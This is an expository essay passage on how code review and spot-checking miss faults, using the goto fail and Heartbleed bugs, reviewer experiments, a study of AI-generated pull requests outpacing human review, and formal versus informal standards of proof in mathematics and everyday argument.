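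When the program reaches the second `goto`, the last operation has just succeeded, so `err` is zero. The program skips the remaining steps, including the signature check, and returns zero, which the rest of the software treats as a valid signature. An attacker who could intercept a connection could therefore present a bank's real certificate with their own key. The fault affected most software on iPhones and Macs, but not Chrome or Firefox, which used a different library.

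*The Apple goto fail vulnerability* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that the fault was absent from the last release of iOS 5 in May 2012 and present in iOS 6 that September. Apple fixed it on iPhones about 17 months later, on 21 February 2014, and on Macs four days after that. Wheeler cites a press report that the fault seems to have been found by reading the code line by line. Apple has never explained how the extra line got in, and nobody outside the company knows whether a colleague reviewed the change. Wheeler guesses that software merging two programmers' work duplicated the line.

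Langley was confident that either of two colleagues he names would have caught the fault in review, and Wheeler thinks almost any manual review would have been enough to find it. But both wrote after the fault had become famous, and they were looking at two lines already isolated from the rest of the code. Wheeler also concedes that someone reviewing the code superficially might have missed the line because of its indentation, and he quotes a programmer who warned in 2011 that faults of this kind are hard to spot because the layout looks right.

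### OpenSSL's missing check

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that a large share of web servers use. At the end of 2011 it gained a feature called the heartbeat, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and the other sends the same data back. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. These are the lines that matter, with explanations added:

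```c
n2s(p, payload);           /* read the stated length */
pl = p;                    /* the data starts here */
/* ... make room for a reply ... */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);   /* copy that many bytes into it */
```

The program never compares the stated length with the length of the message that arrived. If a client sends one byte of data but states a length of 65,535, the server copies that byte and whatever follows it in memory, then sends it all back. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, note that this memory could include passwords and the server's private keys. They estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable.

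Stephen Henson, an OpenSSL developer, reviewed this change before adding it. His record of it, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, names Robin Seggelmann as the submitter and "steve" (Henson) as the reviewer. The fault entered the code on 31 December 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL disclosed it on 7 April, 27 months after the review.

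Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, supplied the missing comparison, which comes down to two lines:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

The program now ignores a message if its type, length field, stated data and minimum padding add up to more than the message that arrived. A comment in the patch cites section 4 of the protocol's specification for this rule. Seggelmann was the first author of that specification, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012). He almost certainly knew the rule, so the likelier explanation is that he forgot to apply it and Henson did not notice.

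The original change includes a check, in the function that sends heartbeats, that data and padding together do not exceed 16,381 bytes. The check can never fail, because the data in that function is always 18 bytes long and the padding 16. A reviewer who saw it might well have concluded that the author had been careful about lengths.

The function that answers heartbeats lacked a length check and also contained another bug. In the 2011 version, the statement right after the copy uses the pointer `p` instead of `bp`, so it writes the random padding to the wrong place. The line was correct by 2014. The project probably fixed it on 27 February 2012, when it accepted a second change from Seggelmann, *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (2012). Somebody apparently took 58 days to find the wrong line, but the missing check went unnoticed for another two years.

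### Looking for a line that isn't there

A reader who samples lines can find Apple's fault if she picks the duplicated line, because she needs only that line and the one above it to see the error. As with the horse proof, the difficulty is picking the right line.

Checking lines one at a time does not reveal Heartbleed. The code correctly reads the stated length and makes room for a reply of that length. It also copies the data correctly whenever the stated length is accurate. The change added 151 lines to the file that contains this function, and a reader who checked whether each line does what it should would have objected to the misplaced padding and passed the rest. Reading more lines this way would not improve her chance of finding Heartbleed.

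One could object that this depends on what counts as a step. A stricter reader might treat the copying line as an implicit claim that all the bytes to be copied belong to the message, and ask what guarantees it. Then the line is a bad step after all, because its premise is missing. That is a fair description, but she still can't settle the matter by looking at the line. The program might have compared the lengths earlier, in the function that received the message, and then the copy would be safe exactly as written. To be sure that a check is absent, she has to look everywhere it could be. (Omissions in informal arguments raise the same problem, which comes up later.)

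A reader can look for this kind of omission by listing every field that arrives from outside and finding where the program validates it. Wheeler includes this focused manual review among the methods that could have exposed Heartbleed. The heartbeat message has only a few fields, and the program did not validate one of them, the length, so a reader who sampled fields instead of lines would have had a good chance of finding the fault. The method depends on knowing in advance that incoming fields need validating. Wheeler is less sure that it would have caught goto fail, because the reviewer might have concentrated on another part of the code.

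### Faults that a program can find

Code is easier to check than prose because programming languages have exact rules. A tool can apply those rules to every line with almost no effort, so reviewers don't need to sample, and they can also run the program on any input.

Langley tested for Apple's fault by setting up a web server that presented a genuine certificate but signed its temporary key with the wrong private key. Any device that loaded the page had the fault. Durumeric and colleagues tested for Heartbleed by sending servers a malformed heartbeat, which vulnerable servers answered instead of ignoring. In both cases, one message from outside was enough to reveal a fault that had been in the code for more than a year, and the sender did not need to read the code.

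In *negative testing*, programmers give a program input that it should reject and check whether it does. Wheeler considers this basic practice for security software and finds Apple's failure to do it embarrassing. Langley was more forgiving, because the fault sits deep in the exchange between browser and server. To test for it, a programmer needs a separate implementation that can send many kinds of invalid message, and Langley could not recall that Chromium had a test for this exact case either. The programmer Mike Bland later wrote such a test for Apple's code, and in an article that davecb quotes in *Finding More Than One Worm In the Apple*, he rejects others' explanations for why no test caught the fault. Bland's test shows that it was possible to test for the fault, but not that a programmer who had never heard of it would have thought to do so.

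Another method is *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to the software under test. A fuzzer usually looks for crashes. Heartbleed did not normally cause one, but a tool that monitors memory can stop the software whenever it reads outside the permitted area, which exposes the fault. Goto fail involves no illegal use of memory, so this kind of fuzzing would have missed it.

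The table compares the main methods. Most of the verdicts are Wheeler's, and his verdicts on Heartbleed draw on his earlier essay, *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014). The four "no" verdicts for Heartbleed are not his, but they follow from the code, which has no unreachable, misaligned or accidentally repeated lines.

| Method | Would it have caught goto fail? | Would it have caught Heartbleed? |
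|---|---|---|
| Tests with input the program should reject | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings about code that can never run | Yes | No |
| Warnings about misleading indentation | Yes | No |
| A search for duplicated lines | Yes | No |
| Measuring which lines the tests run | Yes | No |
| Fuzzing that watches for illegal memory access | No | Yes |
| Fuzzing that examines the program's output | Yes | Yes |
| Review that traces the validation of every incoming field | Perhaps | Yes |
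| Formal methods, which prove properties of the code | Yes | Yes |

Measuring which lines the tests run would have exposed goto fail because no test could reach the lines below the extra `goto`. It would not have exposed Heartbleed, because an ordinary heartbeat runs all the lines that handle a request, and the measurement cannot detect a missing line. To get around this, Wheeler suggests testing several independently written versions of the same software together. Another version may contain the missing check, and the tests that exercise it would then fail on the version without it.

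The search for duplicated lines shows how easily a tool can reduce the number of lines to check. Wheeler tried it on the Linux kernel, which then had about 17 million lines. Leaving out a few font and logo files, he found 5,769 places where a line was repeated, or one for every 2,962 lines. If the fault were a duplicated line like Apple's, the search would be certain to include it, while 5,769 lines picked at random would have about a 0.03% chance of including it. But the search finds only duplicated lines, and nobody had a special reason to look for them before goto fail.

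All of these verdicts were made in hindsight. Most of the methods already existed while the two faults remained in the code for 17 and 27 months, so even if a tool could find a fault, somebody might not run it. But informal arguments have no such tools. Nobody can automatically test a legal opinion on ten thousand malformed cases overnight, or use a compiler to find paragraphs that contribute nothing to its conclusion. A reader can test the conclusion on examples, which is one of the cross-checks discussed later, but she has to work out each example herself.

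### Checks that never ran

Goto fail was dangerous because the program treated a check that had not run as a check that had passed. Wheeler recommends setting a function's result to failure at the start and changing it to success only after every check has succeeded. Apple's extra line would then have made the function reject good signatures along with bad ones. Users would have complained at once that they could not connect, whereas the actual fault let connections go through and gave them nothing to complain about.

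Compilers can also miss such faults. GCC once had an option that warned about code that can never run. Its developers removed the warning because it was unreliable, but the compiler still accepted the option and ignored it. Programmers who switched it on and saw no warnings could easily have believed that their code was clean. Langley found that GCC and Clang both gave no warning about code like Apple's, even with the setting that is supposed to turn on all warnings. Clang has a warning for such code, but that setting leaves it out. GCC added a warning about misleading indentation in 2016, partly in response to the Apple fault.

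Durumeric and colleagues also made this mistake when they measured Heartbleed. Their scanner recorded every server as safe until a test showed otherwise, so a server whose test timed out was still recorded as safe. They discovered the problem by comparing scans and estimate that it misclassified between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers.

The earlier application of Bayes' rule to spot-checks assumes that the check took place. If it might not have, a clean result is even weaker evidence. This matters for human readers too, because an approval without comments looks the same whether the reviewer studied every line or none.

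### What reviewers find in experiments

Two famous faults cannot show how often reviewers miss faults. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving many people the same code with known faults in it.

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation on software security from the University of California, Berkeley, reports one such study. The researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. The first kind allowed a user's text to run as a database command, and the second allowed it to run as code in other people's browsers. In the third, the application acted on a request without confirming that the user meant to send it. No developer found all seven vulnerabilities. Effectiveness was low overall and varied greatly between reviewers.

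All three kinds of vulnerability come from leaving out a precaution, so the experiment is better evidence about faults like Heartbleed than about faults like goto fail. The developers were also reviewing a small program and knew that their task was to check its security. Reviewers in ordinary work have a larger program and other things to think about. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security when they described what they look for in a review.

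More experienced or better educated reviewers did no better in the Berkeley experiment. A study of only 30 people can easily miss a moderate effect, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a senior reviewer's approval is much safer than a junior's. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they object rather than how well they tell good code from bad. A project that picks reviewers by the number of faults they find will then also get more false alarms to investigate.

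In an online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to validate its input properly, the same kind of fault that caused Heartbleed. They then reviewed it again after a prompt about the problem. They found the fault much more easily when the code made a well-known type of attack visible. The prompt also helped, but many participants still could not find the fault when the code did not make a familiar attack visible. These results fit the idea that reviewers mostly recognise patterns they have met before. Voevodsky similarly explained that his own error lasted so long because his argument resembled ones that readers knew to be correct.

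Faults also get past reviewers in well-run projects. Researchers studying Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers review each other's changes, collected 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that let one through. These figures do not show how often reviewers miss defects, because the researchers selected the two groups separately and nobody can count undiscovered defects.

### More code than people can read

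In all these cases somebody had time to read the code, but AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before the author merges it into the main version. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

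The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share they approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

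People did more reviewing in total than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages cover about the same period, the number that drew a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, they found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. These pull requests also attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Human reviewers came to give all changes less attention, whether a person or an AI had written them.

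The researchers looked for signs of damage and found none. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss many defects.

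These measures are close to useless for the faults discussed here. OpenSSL's misplaced padding, the more visible of its two heartbeat bugs, apparently took 58 days to fix, far longer than two weeks. Goto fail lasted 17 months and Heartbleed 27, while the study covers only the ten months after the company set its target. If a fault like either of them had entered the company's code in the summer of 2025, the figures up to April 2026 would probably look the same.

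It is hard to say how much the company lost by reducing human review. If human reviewers miss most security faults anyway, as the Berkeley experiment suggests, replacing some of their work may do little harm, and an AI reviewer at least reads every change it receives. But researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the AI system that wrote the code, especially if the two are built on similar models, and then its approval is not an independent check. The study covers one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use, so other companies may not have reduced human review as much. But reviewers are likely to face similar pressure wherever AI makes the amount of code grow faster than the number of people who can read it.

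## Why informal steps have no fixed standard of validity

Formal logic has rules as exact as those of a programming language, but ordinary language does not. A reader who checks one step of an informal argument therefore also has to decide what would make the step acceptable.

### What a formal system supplies

Alama and Kahle's *Checking proofs* describes one of the simplest formal systems, a Hilbert-style calculus. A proof in this system is a list of formulas. Each formula must be a stated assumption, have the form of an axiom (such as "p or not p"), or follow from two earlier lines by modus ponens, which allows B once the list contains both A and "if A, then B". A checker only has to compare symbols and doesn't need to know what A and B mean. A line that meets none of these conditions is wrong.

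Fixed rules make proofs longer. Alama and Kahle prove a fact about sets that is hardly more than a definition in three steps in Mizar, a proof-checking program that fills small gaps by itself. With one basic rule per line, the same proof takes 44 lines. The printed version has a few misprints, which show how strict a fixed rule is. Line 16, for example, cites line 13 as its reason when it needs line 7. A human reader can see what was meant and carry on, but a program would reject the line.

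### What prose leaves out

Mathematicians writing for each other leave most of these lines out. They don't state premises that everyone in the field knows, they write "clearly" where a reason would go, and they leave routine calculations to the reader. They also rely on known results, some of which nobody has written down. Weber, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who was suspicious of this as a graduate student but found that people could explain the result or tell him where to look when he asked.

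Some stock phrases stand for whole arguments. A proof about two different numbers a and b may begin "without loss of generality, let a be the larger". Burgess and De Toffoli point out in *What is Mathematical Rigor?* that this often relies on an unstated symmetry argument, that swapping the letters would turn the proof for one case into a proof for the other. This is true only if the rest of the proof treats a and b alike, so a reader must read the rest to check the phrase.

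Weber uses the word *warrant* for the general principle that takes an author from earlier statements to a new one. If the author does not state the warrant, each reader has to supply one and judge whether it is acceptable, and different readers may supply different warrants. A gap that the author could fill in a minute also looks the same on the page as one that nobody can fill, which is a particular problem with AI-written proofs (discussed in a later section).

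### One sentence about dominoes

A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. The usual proof is two sentences long. Each domino covers one white and one black square, so any area that dominoes cover has as many white squares as black. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has more squares of one colour than the other.

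In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson remarks that anybody can instantly grasp the informal argument that dominoes cannot cover a chess board with two diagonally opposite corners removed. His translation of it for the proof-checking program Isabelle has 13 theorems. He proves that any area covered by dominoes has equal numbers of black and white squares by adding one domino at a time. An empty area has no squares of either colour, and each new domino adds one of each, provided that it doesn't overlap the dominoes already there. Before that, he had to prove that a domino covers one square of each colour, which took him a couple of hours. He also proved that a full board has equal numbers of black and white squares, a step informal versions never include, and that a finite set gets smaller when an element is removed.

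Most published versions of the proof don't mention that the board is finite. This premise is essential, because dominoes can cover an infinite chessboard that is missing one black square.

Another reader could justify the first sentence by pairing each white square with the black square under the same domino. This pairing shows that there are as many white squares as black, even on an infinite board. She needs the board to be finite only for the second sentence, where taking away two white squares must leave fewer white squares than black. Paulson needs a finite board for the first sentence as well, because adding dominoes one at a time would never fill an infinite one. Both readers are right, but they disagree about whether the first sentence has an unstated premise, and a spot-checker checking that sentence could reasonably give either answer.

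Paulson's script is under 120 lines, and he compares it with other people's versions of 300, 400 and over 500 lines. The gap between prose and formal text is also large in research mathematics. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe a recent proof of about 13,000 words with 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. Its translation into Lean has at least 910 definitions and results.

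### A "therefore" with two readings

Two readers can also disagree about whether a step is valid. DeDeo and Duede give this example of a flawed proof of a true theorem, namely that there is no largest prime. Assume there is a largest prime, N. Multiply together all the numbers up to N and add 1 to get M. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

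They find the error in the "therefore". A number with no divisors from 2 to N is not necessarily prime. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 times 11.

However, the step comes after the assumption that N is the largest prime, and a reader who lets the author use that assumption can defend the step. If M were not prime, it would have a smaller prime factor. That factor could be at most N, because by assumption no prime is larger, but no number from 2 to N divides M. So M is prime. The step is invalid if its only premise is the sentence before it, and valid if the opening assumption also counts as a premise. In a formal proof, the author would have had to cite the lines she was using. The word "therefore" doesn't specify them, so someone must decide what the premises are before applying the definition of local validity.

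### Informal proofs as pointers to formal ones

Many philosophers and mathematicians think that formal logic indirectly supplies the missing standard. They hold that an informal proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Hamami (2019) calls this the standard view in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*. He traces it to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, and describes it as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today. Jeremy Avigad defends it. Jody Azzouni holds a related view, that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation but is not an abbreviated version of it.

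Burgess and De Toffoli ask why mathematicians and logicians agree so well about what is provable when they mean such different things by a proof. The view that every good informal proof has a formal counterpart would explain this agreement. It would also explain why mathematical results last.

Hamami separates the condition that a proof ought to meet from the way mathematicians judge proofs in practice. The standard view needs to link the two by showing that proofs mathematicians accept can be translated into formal proofs. He concludes that the view withstands criticism better than its critics suppose, but that it depends on an account of how mathematicians judge proofs, which observation could show to be wrong. *Rigor and formalization* (2024) objects that his version rests on controversial claims about knowledge and the mind, and that it gives up the view's original purpose of making sense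 of rigour in practice.

Other critics doubt that the formal counterpart can fill its role in this view. Yehuda Rav argued that a derivation leaves out some of what is valuable in a proof. Tanswell, in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, objects that each informal proof has too many formal counterparts. The domino proof has several, and its two sentences give no basis for choosing one.

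DeDeo and Duede argue that an informal proof is good only if some formal proof follows its steps. A formal proof of the same theorem is not enough, because Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem would then count as good, now that others have proved the theorem. They describe the match between the two proofs as a map from each informal step to one or more formal steps that keeps track of which steps depend on which. They think people can gather evidence for such a match but cannot be certain of it.

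Even if the standard view is correct, it does not give a checker a usable rule for judging a single step. She could write out the derivation, but that is formalisation, which takes far longer than a spot-check. Otherwise she has to estimate whether she could write it out. Bourbaki's mathematician stops when he judges, from "his experience and mathematical flair", that the rest would only take patience. This may be a sensible way to work, but people with different experience get different answers.

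A failed attempt to fill a gap is also hard to interpret, because the gap may be impossible to fill or the reader may not have seen how. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Programs that fill gaps have the same difficulty. Alama and Kahle quote the Mizar researcher Piotr Rudnicki's explanation that a rejection means only that the program could not confirm the inference. But a program at least applies the same standard of obviousness every time.

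### Do mathematicians agree anyway?

Mathematicians might share an unwritten standard. If they do, they should usually agree on whether a given step is valid, and several experiments have tested whether they agree.

Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory, a field in which none of them specialised. Between them they considered 225 statements and accepted 199, 122 of them immediately and without comment. For the other 77, they gave a short proof 15 times, an informal reason 33 times, examples 19 times and an explanation that fitted no category 10 times. One mathematician accepted a claim about all even numbers after trying only the number 2. The claim was true, but no standard rule of logic allows that inference from a single example. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs,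 which would fit the standard view, or may have been content with high confidence.

The mathematicians' verdicts mostly agreed. On six of the eight arguments, everyone who reached a verdict gave the same one, although most ran out of time before the last two arguments. On a seventh there was one dissenter, who disliked the awkward opening lines. They split on the remaining one, a five-line student proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The student wrote that n² = 3x, so n·n = 3x, and "thus" 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians saw that the gap can be filled by a standard theorem, which says that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. But they disagreed about whether the student was entitled to leave that out. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and the eighth said it depended on whether the student had already met the theorem.

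Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

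This last result suggests that most of them had not simply overlooked a problem. According to *What Is Mathematics, Really?*, derivationists, who explain the correctness of informal proofs by formal derivations, can explain disagreement only as a mistake. They could reply that one side misjudged how easy the gap is to fill, or that people dislike backing down. But without a rule for how large a gap may be, it is hard to say which side made the mistake. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today do not share a single standard of validity.

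Other results point towards consensus. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019) report the figures in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*. There was over 98% agreement in accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and in rejecting an argument from examples alone. Only 39% accepted a proof that consisted of a picture, and 62% accepted one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree with them.

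Davies and colleagues also had 29 mathematicians compare 175 short explanations of what a proof is. When they randomly split the mathematicians into two groups, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.68, against 0.39 for judges with no training in mathematics. They take this as broad agreement about what people should say about proof. It is less direct evidence of agreement on whether a step is valid, because people can share a definition and apply it differently.

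These findings are compatible. Inglis and colleagues used one argument, so they showed that strong disagreement happens but not how often. Weber and Czocher's results suggest that disagreement is rare for proofs of a familiar kind, and most steps in most proofs are familiar. In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) tries to explain mathematicians' skill at resolving disputes about validity by how they learn to read and write proofs. If agreement comes from shared training, people with different training should agree less, which may be why applied and pure mathematicians differed. Shared training can also produce shared mistakes, as in the seminar whose members all accepted a false proof of Grunwald's theorem.

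### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

Alama and Kahle observe that a teacher may reject an equation that a student asserts without justification and accept the same equation from a colleague five minutes later. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) tested this in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*. They showed nine mathematicians at one American university three proofs with small omissions, first saying that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture and later saying that a student had written them.

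Most of the nine mathematicians accepted the proofs when judging them as a colleague's work but were more critical when judging them as a student's. All of them could follow the reasoning across the gaps in both cases. One said she would accept a gap from a student on a more advanced course but not from a beginner. Another said she read a colleague's proof assuming it was correct.

The colleague's version always came first, so rereading the proofs may explain some of the extra criticism. The mathematicians were also grading the student, and a grader may want to see that a student knows a reason even when the grader already knows it. This is sensible in teaching, but the verdict then depended partly on something outside the text. Readers also accept larger gaps from authors they trust more, including gaps those authors could not have filled, which is partly why Voevodsky's error survived for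 years.

### Steps that a further fact can undo

In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows whatever premises one adds, so a checker who has confirmed a step can ignore everything else that is true. But most reasoning in law, science and policy is *defeasible*, which means that a good inference can stop being good when one learns another true premise.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a standard account of informal reasoning in his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the evidence, his nationality is the claim, and the warrant connecting them is the principle that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone challenges the warrant, the nationality laws of the time can back it up. The word "presumably" allows for exceptions,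 for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreigners. Toulmin also held that different fields back up their warrants differently. Lawyers cite statutes and scientists cite observations, so a test for good legal steps would not work for scientific ones.

New information can make an informal step unreasonable, and further information can make it reasonable again. A town lowers the speed limit on a road, and crashes fall from 40 in one year to 28 in the next. A report infers that the lower limit probably reduced crashes, which is reasonable if one knows nothing else. But suppose a bypass opened on the same day and the traffic counter recorded 30% fewer cars. Crashes also fell by 30%, so the rate per recorded car has not changed, and the figures no longer support the conclusion, though they don't show that the limit was useless. If it then turns out that workmen had moved the counter to a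 quieter stretch of the road, and a corrected count shows almost no fall in traffic, the inference is reasonable again.

All of these premises are true, and the sentence in the report has not changed. Whether it is a good step depends on the bypass and the counter, and the report may mention neither. A reader looking for Heartbleed's missing check also had to search widely, but only within a finite program, whereas facts that bear on a road could be anywhere. Scientists face this problem too. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The following year, they found a badly connected optical cable in their timing system.

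Adding the premise that nothing else important changed on the road would bring the speed-limit step much closer to a deduction. But a checker would then have to decide whether that premise is true, which would still require knowing about the bypass and the counter.

Courts use procedure to limit the search for exceptions. Someone who wants to rely on an exception, for example that they signed a contract under threat, normally has to raise it and offer evidence. A judge can then rule on the contract without investigating everything that might have gone wrong, but the ruling depends partly on what the parties thought to raise.

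### How much of a local rule remains

Spot-checking requires a fixed local rule, and readers of mathematics can get closer to one if they first agree on what an author may assume. If Weber had told his eight mathematicians whether the student's course had covered the theorem about primes, most of their disagreement would probably have disappeared. Agreeing on assumptions is practical for a first-year course, but in research the list of accepted results is enormous and partly unwritten. Readers would also still have to consult other parts of the text to check a step that uses a phrase like "without loss of generality".

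Even high agreement between readers may not be enough for checking a long argument. Suppose that two competent readers would give the same verdict on 99% of steps. If they both check the same 20 steps, they will disagree about at least one 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20), treating the steps as independent. Over 999 steps they would disagree on about ten, even though they may be looking for a single fatal flaw. The earlier calculations about readers who make mistakes also assume that it is settled which steps are bad. Where it is not, readers can disagree about whether a flagged step is a real flaw or a false alarm.

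Agreeing on assumptions in advance helps much less with defeasible steps, because the fact that would defeat a step may be one that nobody thought to list. A reader who accepts such a step is reporting that she knows of nothing that defeats it. The value of her report depends on what she knows about the subject, and a second reader with the same knowledge adds little.

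## Errors that cannot be found in any single step

An argument can fail even if every step passes and all readers agree that it does. A step's local validity depends only on its own premises and conclusion, but the whole argument also depends on how its steps fit together. In a 2012 post on errors in mathematical papers, the mathematician Terence Tao describes two faults of this kind, ambiguity and circularity. He also discusses objections that show an argument must be wrong without showing where. These objections come up later. Most of the examples below are invented and very short, but a later section describes the same faults in AI-written proofs.

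### A term that changes its meaning

Tao describes an error caused by ambiguity, in which A implies B in one sense of B, B in another sense implies C, and the author concludes that A implies C. Suppose a hospital argues in a report that waiting times have fallen, since patients now get a first appointment after 40 days instead of 60. Ten pages later, it argues that patients get treatment sooner, since waiting times have fallen. The first inference is fine if "waiting time" means the wait for an appointment, and the second is fine if it means the wait for treatment. But if the gap between appointment and treatment has grown from 30 days to 55, patients now get treatment after 95 days instead of 90.

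When a term changes meaning between two passages, a reader who sees only one of them will probably take the term in the sense that makes that passage correct. She has to read both to notice the change. If the switch involves just two of an argument's 999 steps, a random sample of 20 steps includes both about 0.04% of the time, compared with 2% for a single bad step. Even if she reads a random half of the argument, her chance of seeing both is only 25%.

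Whole sentences can be ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a 1964 argument by Michael Scriven that not every event is predictable. Scriven imagined a Predictor who has all the information needed to predict people's choices, and an Avoider who has the same information and wants to be unpredictable. Avoider works out what Predictor will predict and does something else. Both need enough time to finish calculating. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that "both have enough time" has two meanings. Suppose, for example, that each needs an hour more than the other uses. Then either can finish if the other's time is fixed, but Scriven's argument requires both to finish against each other, and they can't.

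When an argument uses one word in two senses, the error is the move from one sense to the other, which the author never wrote down. A spot-checker samples only the written steps, so her sample cannot include that move. A formal proof would need a different symbol for each sense, so a program checking it would reject the move.

### Two claims that rest on each other

A biographer argues in chapter 3 that a disputed diary is genuine because a reliable servant said she saw her employer writing it. In chapter 8, the biographer argues that the servant was reliable because her account of the household matches the diary. Each inference is reasonable given its premise. Together they suggest only that the diary and the servant are either both trustworthy or both untrustworthy, since her account could match the diary just as well if it was a forgery and she was complicit.

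In a formal proof, a line can use only earlier lines, so the reasoning cannot be circular. In prose, writers often refer forward to later chapters or to other publications, and a circular argument may pass through a dozen claims before it returns to the first.

Some loops are harmless. Mathematicians often show that three statements are equivalent by proving that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A, but they don't conclude that any of the three is true. Some philosophers, called coherentists, tolerate certain forms of circular reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But even a coherentist would presumably want the diary and the servant to agree with other evidence as well as with each other.

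### A missing case

Here is a false proof that the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is always a multiple of 3. If the smaller number is a multiple of 3, so is the product. If the larger number is a multiple of 3, so is the product. Both steps are correct, but the proof omits pairs in which neither number is a multiple of 3, such as 4 and 5, whose product is 20.

A careful reader would ask whether the two cases cover everything. In harder subjects, the missing case may be one that nobody has thought of. Under Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. But a square picture frame with a bevelled front and back has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Viteri and DeDeo mention long-standing gaps in proofs of this theorem in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), and suggest that the steps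 seemed so obviously true that people neglected flaws in more basic claims.

Outside mathematics there is often no complete list of cases to check an argument against. Suppose a company chooses between two warehouses by adding up rent, wages and transport. It gets every figure right but leaves out flooding, which happens every few years at the cheaper site. As with Heartbleed's missing length check, each line is correct and the error is an omission. A reader has to know something about warehouses or the local river to notice it.

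### Pieces that do not fit together

Suppose the world is divided into 24 time zones, and the clocks in each zone are set one hour ahead of those in the zone to its west. This rule works for any two neighbouring zones, and for any ten in a row. But a traveller who follows it east through all 24 will come home with her watch showing tomorrow's date. The zones can't all follow the rule, which is why there is an international date line.

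An argument has the same fault if its author checks each piece of a construction but not whether the pieces are compatible. Grunwald's false theorem about powers went wrong in this way, since 16 has an eighth root modulo every odd prime, but no rational number is an eighth root of 16. A plan can also fail this way, for example if six government departments each show that they can hire the 200 engineers they need, but only 500 engineers are available.

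### An argument for a different claim

A council asks whether a bus lane would shorten the average journey, and a consultant correctly shows that it would save each bus passenger four minutes. But if 100 of every 1,000 travellers take the bus, and the other 900 each lose a minute in their cars, the average journey becomes half a minute longer. A reader could check every step of the consultant's work and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in treating the result as an answer to the council's question.

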